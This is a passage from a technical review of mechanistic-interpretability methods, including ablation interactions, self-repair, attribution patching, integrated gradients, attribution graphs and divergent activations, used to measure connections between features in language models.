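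L9H9 has the highest denoising score of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-highest noising score. L9H6 is the second most helpful head in the denoising test but ranks 142nd in the noising test, where its score has the opposite sign. Someone who ran only the noising test would conclude that L9H6 hurts the task.

L5H5 and L8H6 show the opposite pattern. Their original outputs have almost no effect in the altered prompt, presumably because the copying heads then read different names and cannot affect the logits of the original ones. When the prompt contains the original names, both heads are among the most important in the network.

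These values are averages. For 22 of the 26 heads, the denoising score's standard deviation across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean. The means are estimated precisely, but they don't reliably predict what a head does on any one prompt.

### Changing several components together

Scores for single components don't add up when an experimenter changes several at once. For two components A and B, the discrepancy is the cross-interaction:

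cross-interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating A − effect of ablating B

For an AND, ablating either input or both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. For an OR, only ablating both has any effect, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. These signs are the reverse of those for INT. A positive cross-interaction means that each component matters more once the other is ablated, as when one backs up the other.

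Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that two early MLP blocks in GPT-2 small overlap in function on the greater-than task. Ablating one lowered the model's preference for valid years by 0.374, and ablating the other lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate effects.

Ablating a larger group of heads can do less damage than ablating only some of them. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference (the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's) by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The damage was smaller on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated, so their combined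 effect changed from favouring the correct name to favouring the wrong one.

In general, the effect of ablating a group is the sum of its members' individual effects plus a cross-interaction for every pair, trio and larger subset. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ subsets, so nobody can measure all of them.

### Compensation after a removal

Ablating a component can also change what later components contribute. "Interpretability in the Wild" (2022), which mapped the indirect-object circuit, reported that ablating the heads that usually copy the recipient's name caused other heads to copy it instead. The paper suggested that dropout during training might be the cause.

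*The Hydra Effect* ruled out dropout as a general explanation for compensation, because the 7-billion-parameter model it studied had been trained without dropout. The experiments ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measurements. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the top token's logit straight through the residual stream. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated. The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation also removes the layer's input to later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

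Two downstream changes accounted for the gap: a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top token, lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, and almost all the compensation came from the MLP blocks.

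Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, using ordinary training text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output with a randomly drawn one lowers that logit by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3. They found repair across model families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

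Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm rather than backups. Before the final readout, LayerNorm divides the residual vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, which shrinks the divisor and makes every remaining contribution larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to this step, though they offer the figure only as a rough indication. On the tokens where one head's direct effect was highest, the divisor shrank in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under random draws. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its original value.

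Another part of the compensation came from a small number of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons that did this differed between prompts. For the head that Rushing and Nanda examined most closely, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens.

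### Backup or standing opposition

A network that subtracts 0.7 whenever a head adds 1 does so on every normal run. Ablating the head reveals this compensation rather than triggering it as a response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this explains self-repair in general.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They set these core neurons to values between and beyond those the neurons take on a true statement and its false partner. They call the position on this scale the dose, λ, which is +1 at the original value, −1 at the partner's value and 0 at the midpoint. At each dose, they measured how much other neurons and weight directions contributed to the correct verdict.

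If a downstream unit were a true backup, its contribution should stay flat until the core signal became weak enough, then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found roughly straight lines:

contribution = own + γλ

Of the 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 units, which the paper calls counterweights, contribute more to the verdict as the core's signal weakens. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The slope γ is an interaction in the sense used above, because it measures how one unit's effect changes with another unit's value.

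The dose scale also clarifies what ordinary ablation does. If m is the midpoint of a feature's two values, and Δ is the partner's value minus the original, then inserting v gives

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

In the toy network where a is 2 or 4, with the original value at a dose of +1 and the partner's at −1, zeroing a on the input where it was 4 gives a dose of −3, far past the partner's value. Zeroing it where it was 2 gives +3, which exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it. The plural-noun feature is 6 on "keys" and 0 on "key", so zeroing it on "keys" gives its value on "key", a dose of exactly −1.

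There is good evidence that the response is linear between −1 and +1. Below −1 it levels off, and Ahmad and colleagues don't claim that it is linear there. Zero ablation can fall well outside this range, so applying their account to zero ablation is partly extrapolation. They also tested only one kind of judgement, on units they had selected because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth.

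The indirect-object results partly support them. L10H7, which normally makes the correct name less likely, had a noising score of −1.249 in the intact model and +0.27 after the three main copying heads were ablated. Its score changed more than that of any of the eight so-called backup heads. Of the four backup heads that most resemble the copying heads, three hardly responded.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that some backup is separate from the release of suppression. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, suppression fell almost to zero and backup heads contributed more. They then removed the retrieval heads' direct signal from the inputs of selected later heads only. The suppressing heads still responded, but the backup heads did not, so the backup heads were probably responding to changes in other components rather than directly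 to the missing signal.

### What compensation does to a connection estimate

Suppose that feature A adds 0.5 to a downstream feature D and also activates a suppressor, which subtracts 0.3 from D. Removing A lowers D by only 0.2. Suppose instead that there is no suppressor, but a backup feature is inactive while A is active and adds 0.3 to D when A is gone. Removing A also lowers D by 0.2 in this case.

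The score of 0.2 correctly predicts what happens to D in both networks, but it underestimates the direct connection from A to D by 60%. If the compensation were 0.6, the score would also have the wrong sign. Holding the suppressor or the backup at its original value, as in path patching, recovers the 0.5 in both cases if the experimenter knows which component to hold.

Halving A can distinguish the two networks. With a proportional suppressor, D falls by 0.25 and recovers 0.15, for a net loss of 0.1. A backup that needs a larger loss to activate stays inactive, so D falls by the full 0.25. The same test helps identify the extra connections that ablation produces. Removing A makes the backup rise, so a map based on ablation will include a suppressive link from A to the backup. If the backup doesn't respond when A moves between its natural values, that link is a hidden pathway.

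Rushing and Nanda note that compensation is less of a problem when researchers only need to decide which components belong in a circuit, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after losing most of their measured effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* makes the same point about the 30% of the effect that remained after compensation in the Hydra-effect experiments. Measuring functional connectivity, however, requires the size of each effect, which no constant correction will recover. *The Hydra Effect* warns that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, so the strongest connections may be the most underestimated.

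### Removing parts in many combinations

If the effect of removing one part depends on which others are present, researchers can remove parts in many combinations. Neuroscientists tested this approach on a network they had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. With 19 neurons and 51 connections, the network was small enough to examine completely. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play.

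One study silenced every neuron in a network and cut every connection, one at a time. The most damaging single cut was to a connection from neuron 0 back to itself. But silencing neuron 0, which removes that connection and its ten others, did almost no harm.

One input excites neuron 0, which stands for "no action", and the loop inhibits it. Cutting only the loop lets the neuron become increasingly active until, after about 150 time steps, it outcompetes the neurons for moving and firing and the player freezes. Cutting the excitatory input as well prevents this. The one-at-a-time tests correctly showed that the loop was important, but they gave the input almost no importance and wrongly suggested that neuron 0 could be ignored.

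The researchers then used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. A part's Shapley value is the average drop in performance when that part is removed, taken over all possible orders of removing the parts one by one. The values of all the parts add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with all the parts removed.

A simplified version of the game player shows the calculation. Let performance be 0 if only the loop is cut, and 1 otherwise.

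| Removal order | Loss when the loop goes | Loss when the input goes |
|---|---|---|
| Loop, then input | 1 | −1 |
| Input, then loop | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | −½ |

Removing each part separately from the intact network would give 1 for the loop and 0 for the input. The Shapley values show that the input is harmful without the loop to restrain it. In the real network, they likewise gave the input a large negative value and ranked neuron 0 as the most important.

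The number of combinations doubles with each added neuron or connection, so 19 neurons have 524,288 combinations and 51 connections have more than 10¹⁵. The researchers therefore sampled 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections, which still required about 70,000 distinct combinations with 16 games each. To measure interactions between pairs of connections, they cut the sample to 100 orders. Sparse features reduce the computation somewhat, because zeroing an inactive feature does nothing. With 32 active features at one token position, 1,000 orders would take about 32,000 runs for each input, which is feasible for a few inputs but not for mapping a whole model.

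Shapley values also lose the distinction between AND and OR. When the two "parts" are a component and the rest of the network, the component's Shapley value is the average of its noising and denoising scores, or PIE + INT/2, which is ½ for both gates. The game-playing study therefore computed pairwise interactions separately, to distinguish parts that depend on each other from parts that duplicate each other.

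### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat INT as a result rather than try to remove it. They point out that the only methods guaranteed to control for interactions would need a full search over combinations of components, and they show that removing INT from single scores causes new mistakes. When they rank heads by denoising alone, eight of the nine heads that detect repeated names or track token positions drop out of the top 26, even though the circuit depends on them.

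More interestingly, they argue that the interactions follow a pattern. INT was negative for all three main copying heads and positive for the heads that detect the repeated name. It was also positive for the two heads that suppress the correct name, but those heads differ in having negative denoising scores. They compare this with epidemiology, where researchers study interactions in their own right. In one Finnish study, alcohol appeared to promote a stomach infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones, so an average effect would have hidden the main finding.

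This is a persuasive argument for measuring interactions, but a less persuasive way to identify what a component does. Three of the five backup heads with a negative INT, which seemed to indicate backup, barely responded when the copying heads were ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also knew the roles in advance and studied an unusually well-separated circuit, and they caution against assuming that other models and tasks are as tidy.

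Nearly all of this evidence concerns attention heads, MLP blocks, whole layers or the nodes of one tiny network. Ahmad and colleagues came closest to features by studying individual neurons and weight directions, but they measured effects on a verdict rather than on a later feature. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* listed compensation between features as an open question. Features could well have more OR-like interactions than heads do, because an autoencoder may split one concept among several features that fire together, so removing one would leave the others in place.

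Measuring the interaction between two SAE features takes four runs per pair of inputs: two unmodified runs, one noising run and one denoising run. If the noising and denoising scores agree, a single number describes the connection reasonably well for those inputs. If they differ, the map should include both scores and the inputs that produced them.

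## Estimating connections from gradients, small changes and weights

Four runs are enough to measure one connection on one pair of inputs, but mapping a whole model takes far more. The GPT-2 small dictionaries that Balcells and colleagues used contain about 300,000 features. One edited run shows how a single upstream feature affects every later feature, so the number of runs depends on the number of upstream features rather than the number of pairs of features. Changing each feature once on each of 1,000 inputs would still take about 300 million runs. If 1% of the features were active on each input, skipping the inactive ones would reduce this to about 3 million.

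Gradients can be used to estimate connections with less computation. A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes per unit of another at the network's current state. A backward pass, which is also used in training, starts from one chosen quantity and works back through the network, computing that quantity's gradient with respect to every earlier activation at once.

### Attribution patching

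To estimate the effect of an edit, multiply the slope by the size of the edit:

estimated change in fⱼ = (v − fᵢ) × ∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the upstream feature, fⱼ is the downstream one, v is the inserted value, and ∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ is the slope at the original activations. This approximation is called attribution patching. Marks and colleagues replace fⱼ with a score for the model's output, which lets them estimate the effect of patching every feature in the network from two forward runs, one on each input, and one backward pass. The formula gives the edited value minus the original one, so its sign is the reverse of the influence score used so far. All figures below are also edited values minus original ones.

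An intervention measures one upstream feature's effect on all downstream features, while a backward pass estimates every upstream feature's effect on one downstream quantity. Kendiukhov's map of layer 5 in Geneformer required 4,065 edits in each of 20 cells, or 81,300 edited runs. Estimating the same map from gradients would take a backward pass for each of 13,824 downstream features in each cell, or about 276,000 in all. Attribution patching therefore saves the most computation when there are many possible causes and few effects to measure.

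The experimenter also has to take the slope before the downstream feature's activation threshold is applied. In the sentence "The key near the cabinet", the plural-verb feature V is −1 before the threshold is applied and 0 after. The slope after the threshold is zero, so the formula predicts no change when the plural-noun feature rises from 0 to 6. The slope before the threshold is ½, so the formula predicts a rise of 3, which correctly takes V from −1 to 2.

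### Averaging the slope along the path

The slope at one point gives the exact effect of an edit only if the response is a straight line from that point to v. In the toy network, where a is 2 or 4 on natural inputs and a hidden pathway switches on below 1, d rises by 1 for each unit of a above 1 and falls by 5 for each unit below it. The gradient at a = 4 does not reflect this change in slope.

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with the average slope along the path from fᵢ to v:

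estimated change in fⱼ = (v − fᵢ) × average of ∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ between fᵢ and v

| Edit to a | True change in d | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 to 4 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 4 to 0 | +2 | −4 | +2 |
| 2 to 0 | +4 | −2 | +4 |

As a goes from 4 to 0, the slope is +1 until a reaches 1 and −5 after that. The average slope is −½, and multiplying it by the change in a, −4, gives the true change in d, +2. Between 4 and 1, d falls by 3, and between 1 and 0 it rises by 5, so the whole reversal comes from a range that no natural input reaches.

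Integrated gradients therefore corrects the gradient's approximation error but keeps the artefact of zero ablation. With enough steps, the small changes it adds up along the path equal the total change that the ablation would have measured. The plain gradient is a bad estimate of zero ablation here, with the wrong sign on both inputs, but it is a good estimate of how a influences d on natural inputs. This is partly luck, because the toy network is linear between 2 and 4, and a real feature may not be.

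In practice the average comes from a few points. Marks and colleagues use ten evenly spaced points, including the inserted value but not the original. For the edit from 4 to 0, three of the ten points fall below the bend, although only a quarter of the path does, so the estimate is +3.2 instead of +2.

They also save computation by moving all the features that don't depend on one another, such as those in one layer, along the path together. Each feature's estimate then includes part of its interaction with the others. In the earlier example of a product whose two factors both rise from 1 to 3, raising one factor alone adds 2 if the other is 1, or 6 if the other is 3. Moving both together gives each factor an estimate of 4, the average.

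Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with actual interventions on real features, measuring effects on the output. Attribution patching was accurate for most of the network but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was considerably more accurate there, so they used it throughout.

### Edges in sparse feature circuits

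For the links between features, Marks and colleagues multiply three numbers. Write y for their score for the model's output:

edge = (∂y/∂fⱼ) × (direct ∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ) × (v − fᵢ)

Like path patching, the direct slope treats every feature between fᵢ and fⱼ as a constant, so the backward pass does not go through those features. In the earlier example with an intermediate feature m, where V = p/6 + m/3 + r/2 − 1, the direct slope from p to V is 1/6. Lowering p from 6 to 0 therefore changes V by −1 directly, which agrees with path patching. If the output score rises by 0.5 for each unit of V, the edge is −0.5.

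Only the last two factors measure functional connectivity. The first measures how much the downstream feature matters for the task, and it can hide a strong connection. If the output did not depend on V, the edge would be zero, even though p would still drive V as before.

A sparse feature circuit deliberately leaves out such connections. Marks and colleagues first drop every feature whose estimated effect on the output falls below a threshold, then estimate edges only among the remaining features and drop the weak edges. This makes the computation practical, but it also means that two features can be connected in the circuit for one task and not in the circuit for another.

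They checked the selected features by setting everything outside the circuit to its mean. About 100 nodes were enough to explain most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, and about 500 were enough for Gemma 2 2B. With neurons, explaining half the performance took roughly 1,500 for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma. The comparison somewhat favors the features, because some of the nodes are reconstruction errors, which are whole vectors rather than single numbers, and because the test skipped the first third of the circuit. The results are good evidence that gradients pick out features that matter, but they don't test the strength of any one edge.

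### Attribution graphs

Another way to make a linear estimate accurate is to build a model whose connections are linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) did this with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output instead of reconstructing the activations it reads. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

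Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest one for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Those prompts were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues excluded any on which the original was more than 80% confident. To study a single prompt, they add the remaining errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine which tokens each head reads, and the normalization divisors at their values in the original model. The resulting model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt.

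The only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation threshold. The influence of a source feature s on a target t is then

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the slope of the target's value before its threshold. The slope adds up every linear route between the two features, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The incoming edges add up to the target's value before the threshold, apart from any constant.

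An edge in this graph equals the amount the target would fall if an experimenter set the source to zero and held all other features fixed. Replacing the source's activation aₛ with a value v from another input would change the target by (v − aₛ) × wₛₜ, so the slope is wₛₜ in both cases. Zero ablation and counterfactual perturbation therefore must agree about a direct connection here. They agree because Ameisen and colleagues froze the parts of the model that could have made them differ, so they may not agree in the original model.

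In the toy network, a transcoder trained only on the natural values of a, 2 and 4, could reproduce d perfectly as a − 1, with no hidden pathway. But it would predict that zeroing a turns d off, while in the real network d becomes 5.

One example in *Circuit Tracing* uses the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for outputting its first letter in the right position, and these promote a feature for outputting "DAG". "National" has almost no influence on the answer in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mostly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show.

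To check the graphs, they changed features in the original model and compared the effects on other features and the output with the graphs' predictions. They describe the results as "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. This test is more relevant to functional connectivity than most of the evidence so far because it includes effects of one feature on another. But since they describe the agreement as qualitative, the pattern of a graph is probably more reliable than the size of a particular edge.

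Other researchers can run the same procedure with *circuit-tracer*, a Python package that computes the direct effects between active transcoder features and lets the user test them by setting features to chosen values.

### Weights that reflect natural inputs

An attribution graph describes one prompt. Because the slopes wₛₜ depend partly on the model's fixed weights, Ameisen and colleagues tried to read connections for all prompts from the weights alone. They found these connections often harder to interpret than the graphs, which they attribute to interference. Because feature directions overlap, two features can have a large weight between them that has no effect, since the features are never active on the same input.

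Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tries to remove these idle connections with a measure called TWERA, which adjusts the weight between two features by how often they are active together, so that the ranking of a feature's downstream connections reflects natural inputs. Using both kinds of evidence helps because two features can be active together without one influencing the other, and the model may never use a connection that exists in its weights.

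The main example is a pair of features that both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answers "Green". Suppressing the first feature changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second doesn't change it. TWERA distinguishes the two features by their connections. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second connects to features for the hexadecimal codes that represent colours in software. When the model is asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

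They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates by how likely they were to be that feature. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
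| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream features from TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections helped more than the promoted tokens did, but even the best result was much closer to chance than to a perfect score. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary. The experiments measured only the model's answers. To test the connections themselves, the researchers would need to suppress a feature and check whether the downstream features at the top of its TWERA list change most.

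Weighting by co-activation may also undervalue suppression. If one feature reliably turns another off, the two will rarely be active together, so a measure based on joint activity could rank the link near the bottom. How serious this is depends on the exact formula, which the update does not give. Features in a hidden pathway are also rarely active together, because they are silent on natural inputs, but in that case an experimenter wants a low rank.

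### When small changes have little effect

All these estimates depend on a slope, which can badly understate a connection because trained networks often barely respond to a small change in their activations but respond strongly to a slightly larger one. Researchers call the ranges where the response is weak activation plateaus.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually moved the residual stream, just after the first layer, from its state on one prompt to its state on another. The output hardly changed over long stretches, called stable regions, and then changed sharply at the boundary between them. Randomly initialized networks had no stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. A path between two prompts usually crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of gates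 switched on or off. Dissimilar prompts fell in different regions, so replacing one prompt's activations with another's can cross a boundary that a small change would not reach.

Suppose a downstream feature is 3 whenever a is above 3.05, 1 whenever a is below 2.95, and changes linearly in between. Moving a from 4 to 2 lowers the feature by 2. The gradient at a = 4 is zero, so attribution patching detects no connection. Ten-point integrated gradients is also off by 2. It estimates a change of −4 because one of its points is at a = 3, where the slope is 20. If the transition between 3 and 1 were at values of a 0.1 higher, no point would fall within it and the estimate would be zero. Actually swapping in a = 2 and measuring the feature gives the correct change of −2. Both values of a occur naturally here, so crossing the transition is part of how the network normally works.

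The strength of a network's response to a change in its activations depends on the change's direction as well as its length. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment in which Gurnee replaced the activations at an early layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them. This disturbed the output more than a random change of the same length. Adding back the reconstruction error avoids this particular disturbance, but the result is a reason not to judge an edit by its length alone.

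Later experiments in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) control for length differently, by rotating the activation vector towards a chosen direction without changing its length. The directions include SAE features, random directions and the main axes along which natural activations vary. Plateaus become more pronounced the further the measurement is from the edit, so a local slope should mislead least when the two features are in adjacent layers.

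Some evidence points towards overestimation. Lindsey, whose results *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* also recounts, found that removing an SAE feature affected the model significantly more than doubling it did. If the response were linear, the two edits would have effects of equal size and opposite sign. Weakening a feature had almost as much effect as removing it. If halving a feature had 90% of the effect of removing it, for instance, extrapolating from the halved feature would overestimate the effect of removal by 80%.

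The pattern may depend on what each feature represents. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. They found separate stable basins along meaningful directions, and steering moved the activations from one basin to another. When they adjusted the strength of each edit to carry the activations into the next basin, the model switched to the target language significantly more often than with a fixed strength. An experimenter measuring connectivity must also choose between fixed and adjusted strengths, since an edit that stops inside a basin may have almost no effect.

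### How far the slope reaches

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared gradient predictions with the effects of real edits to SAE features in four models, on tasks ranging from capital cities to two-digit subtraction. They measured each effect as the change in the log probability of the correct answer.

For small steering edits (a quarter of a standard deviation of the feature's value), the median ratio of the real slope to the predicted one was between 1.000 and 1.001. This confirms that the calculation was right, since any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range. Larger edits are more informative. When the edit was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the prediction still had the right sign for nearly every feature. At five times that size, most of the real effects per unit of edit differed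 from the prediction by more than half the predicted value.

The ranking of features deteriorated sooner as edits grew. Guo and colleagues found that the gradient identified the feature with the strongest response among a task's candidates in all 28 combinations of model and task with edits of one standard deviation, in 16 with edits of one maximum activation, and in 5 with edits five times larger. Random choice would succeed in about 3.

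They also zeroed features one at a time, an edit much closer to the ones in this report:

| Model | Prediction had the right sign | Correlation with the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 0.97 |

The predicted signs are reliable in every model, while the predicted sizes are reliable in GPT-2 and Llama but only moderately reliable in the two Gemma models. The sign percentages exclude ablations that had no effect. Predictions based on how a feature's value correlates with the answer did far worse, with the right sign in 17 to 35% of cases, largely because they used the feature's value only at the last token and predicted no change when the feature was inactive there.

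These results make gradients useful for shortlisting connections, but the connections still need to be measured directly. After ranking the candidates by gradient, an experimenter should run real swaps on the strongest ones and on a random sample of those with slopes near zero. Without the random sample, the experimenter would miss connections hidden by a plateau.

### Why the slope varies with context

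The same feature can have a steep slope on one input and a flat one on another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting the first-order effect of an edit on a concept into three factors. They identify each concept with a set of tokens and measure its expression as the total probability of those tokens. For a small edit, the change in that probability is

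capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the edit spreads the output's logits apart, measured as a standard deviation with each token weighted by its probability. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability, so it is low when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is the correlation between the logit changes and membership of the concept's token set, so it is negative when the edit pushes the model away from the concept.

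Suppose a concept has one token, P is 0.2, and an edit raises that token's logit by 1 and changes no others. Capacity and responsiveness are both 0.4 and alignment is 1, so the predicted increase in P is 0.16, while the true increase is about 0.20. If P starts at 0.01, the same logit change gives a capacity and a responsiveness of about 0.1 each, so the predicted increase is only 0.01. The factors are not independent, because capacity and responsiveness both depend on the current probabilities.

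Shafran and Geva tested the idea with 50 concepts and 16,000 text passages in four models. They computed each direction as the average difference between activations on texts with and without the concept, rather than taking it from an SAE. They then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the edit could suppress its own concept.

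The output was sensitive to a small number of directions, with a median effective number of 23 to 47 depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions changed with the context. Predictions from this sensitivity closely followed the real disturbance to the output over edit strengths from 0.3 to 128. Such a close fit would be unlikely if there were strong plateaus, but the test used random directions, and a close fit over such a wide range can still leave large errors for individual edits.

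The three factors describe effects on the output, but effects on a downstream feature can be split in a similar way. The downstream feature's slope is the dot product of its gradient and the upstream feature's direction. The length of the gradient corresponds to capacity, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors corresponds to alignment. The closest counterpart to responsiveness is the activation threshold, since a small push has no visible effect on a feature far below its threshold. When a connection is strong on one input and weak on another, comparing these quantities shows whether the downstream feature is less sensitive in general on the second input or is sensitive to a different direction.

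### Multiply first, then average

Slopes that vary with context also cause a problem for maps built from averages. To estimate the average effect of zeroing a feature, an experimenter should multiply the feature's value by the slope on each input, then average the products. Multiplying the average value by the average slope is quicker, but the result differs by the covariance between value and slope.

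Suppose a feature is active on one input in four, with a value of 4. The downstream quantity's slope with respect to the feature is +2 on that input and −1 on the other three. Zeroing the feature changes the downstream quantity by −8 on the active input and by 0 on the others, an average of −2. But the feature's average value is 1 and the average slope is −0.25, so the shortcut of multiplying the averages predicts a change of +0.25. It gets the sign wrong because three of the four slopes in the average come from inputs where the feature is already zero.

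Guo and colleagues found that this is common with SAE features. Under zero ablation, the covariance was larger than the shortcut's estimate in 52% of cases for GPT-2, 34% for Gemma 2 2B, 39% for Gemma 2 9B and 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. Including the covariance reversed the sign in 26%, 17%, 18% and 4% of cases, respectively. The Llama figures come from only 23 cases. Sparse features are especially prone to the error because their values vary widely relative to their averages.

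The same thing happens when an experimenter predicts the effect on a single input from a slope averaged over similar inputs. Using each input's own slope in the ablation tests cut the average error by about half in GPT-2 and by almost three quarters in Llama, but by only 10 to 16% in the Gemma models. Marks and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating each effect on its own input before averaging, which requires a backward pass for every input.

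## Checking whether an intervention left the normal operating range

Setting a feature to a value taken from a real input can still push the network outside its normal operating range, because that value may never occur naturally alongside the other current activations.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that combining activations from two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. One input puts the layer at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Taking the first coordinate from the first input and the second from the second gives (r, r), which is √2·r from the centre, about 41% farther out than the farthest natural state. The opposite swap gives (0, 0), which is inside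 the disc, so whether a swap produces a natural state can depend on its direction.

The proof extends to any number of activations. If the natural states form a convex region (one without dents or holes), every swap is safe only when the region is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. In a box, each activation can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Related features don't vary that independently. In the sentences about keys, the plural-noun feature p is 6 when the other signs of a plural, r, are at 4, and 0 when they are at 0. Noising p gives p = 0 with r = 4, which neither sentence produces.

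Grant and colleagues call a state divergent when it lies outside the natural range. They looked for divergence under three common methods in language models. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to the activations. SAE reconstruction replaces the activations with the autoencoder's output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a learned form of patching that trains a rotation of the activation space until swapping some of the rotated coordinates changes the output as the researchers predicted.

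Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, roughly the smallest average distance that one set of points has to move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The SAE result is another reason to add back the reconstruction error. Grant and colleagues stress that these distances don't by themselves make the methods or their conclusions wrong. Whether they are wrong depends on what the later layers do with the unusual state.

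### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims when it does not affect the later computation. In the earlier formula V = p/2 + r/2 − 1, raising p by 1 and lowering r by 1 leaves V unchanged, even if the resulting combination is unusual. Similarly, if a downstream component responds only to a feature's sign, changing the feature from 7 to 2 would not affect the component's output, even if the change created a combination that never normally occurs.

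Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three ReLU units, in which a positive total means class A. On natural class-A inputs, one of the first two units is active and the third is silent. Adding the mean difference between the classes to one class-B state raises its total from 0 to 0.5, which natural class-A inputs also reach, but all of the 0.5 comes from the third unit. An experimenter who looked only at the output would count this as a success but learn nothing about how the network normally recognises class A.

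Swapping one activation can mislead in the same way without switching on any silent unit. In another of their examples, the decision depends on the sign of y = h₁ − h₂ + h₃/2 + h₄/2, and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs.

| State | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input B | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Input A with h₂ from B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

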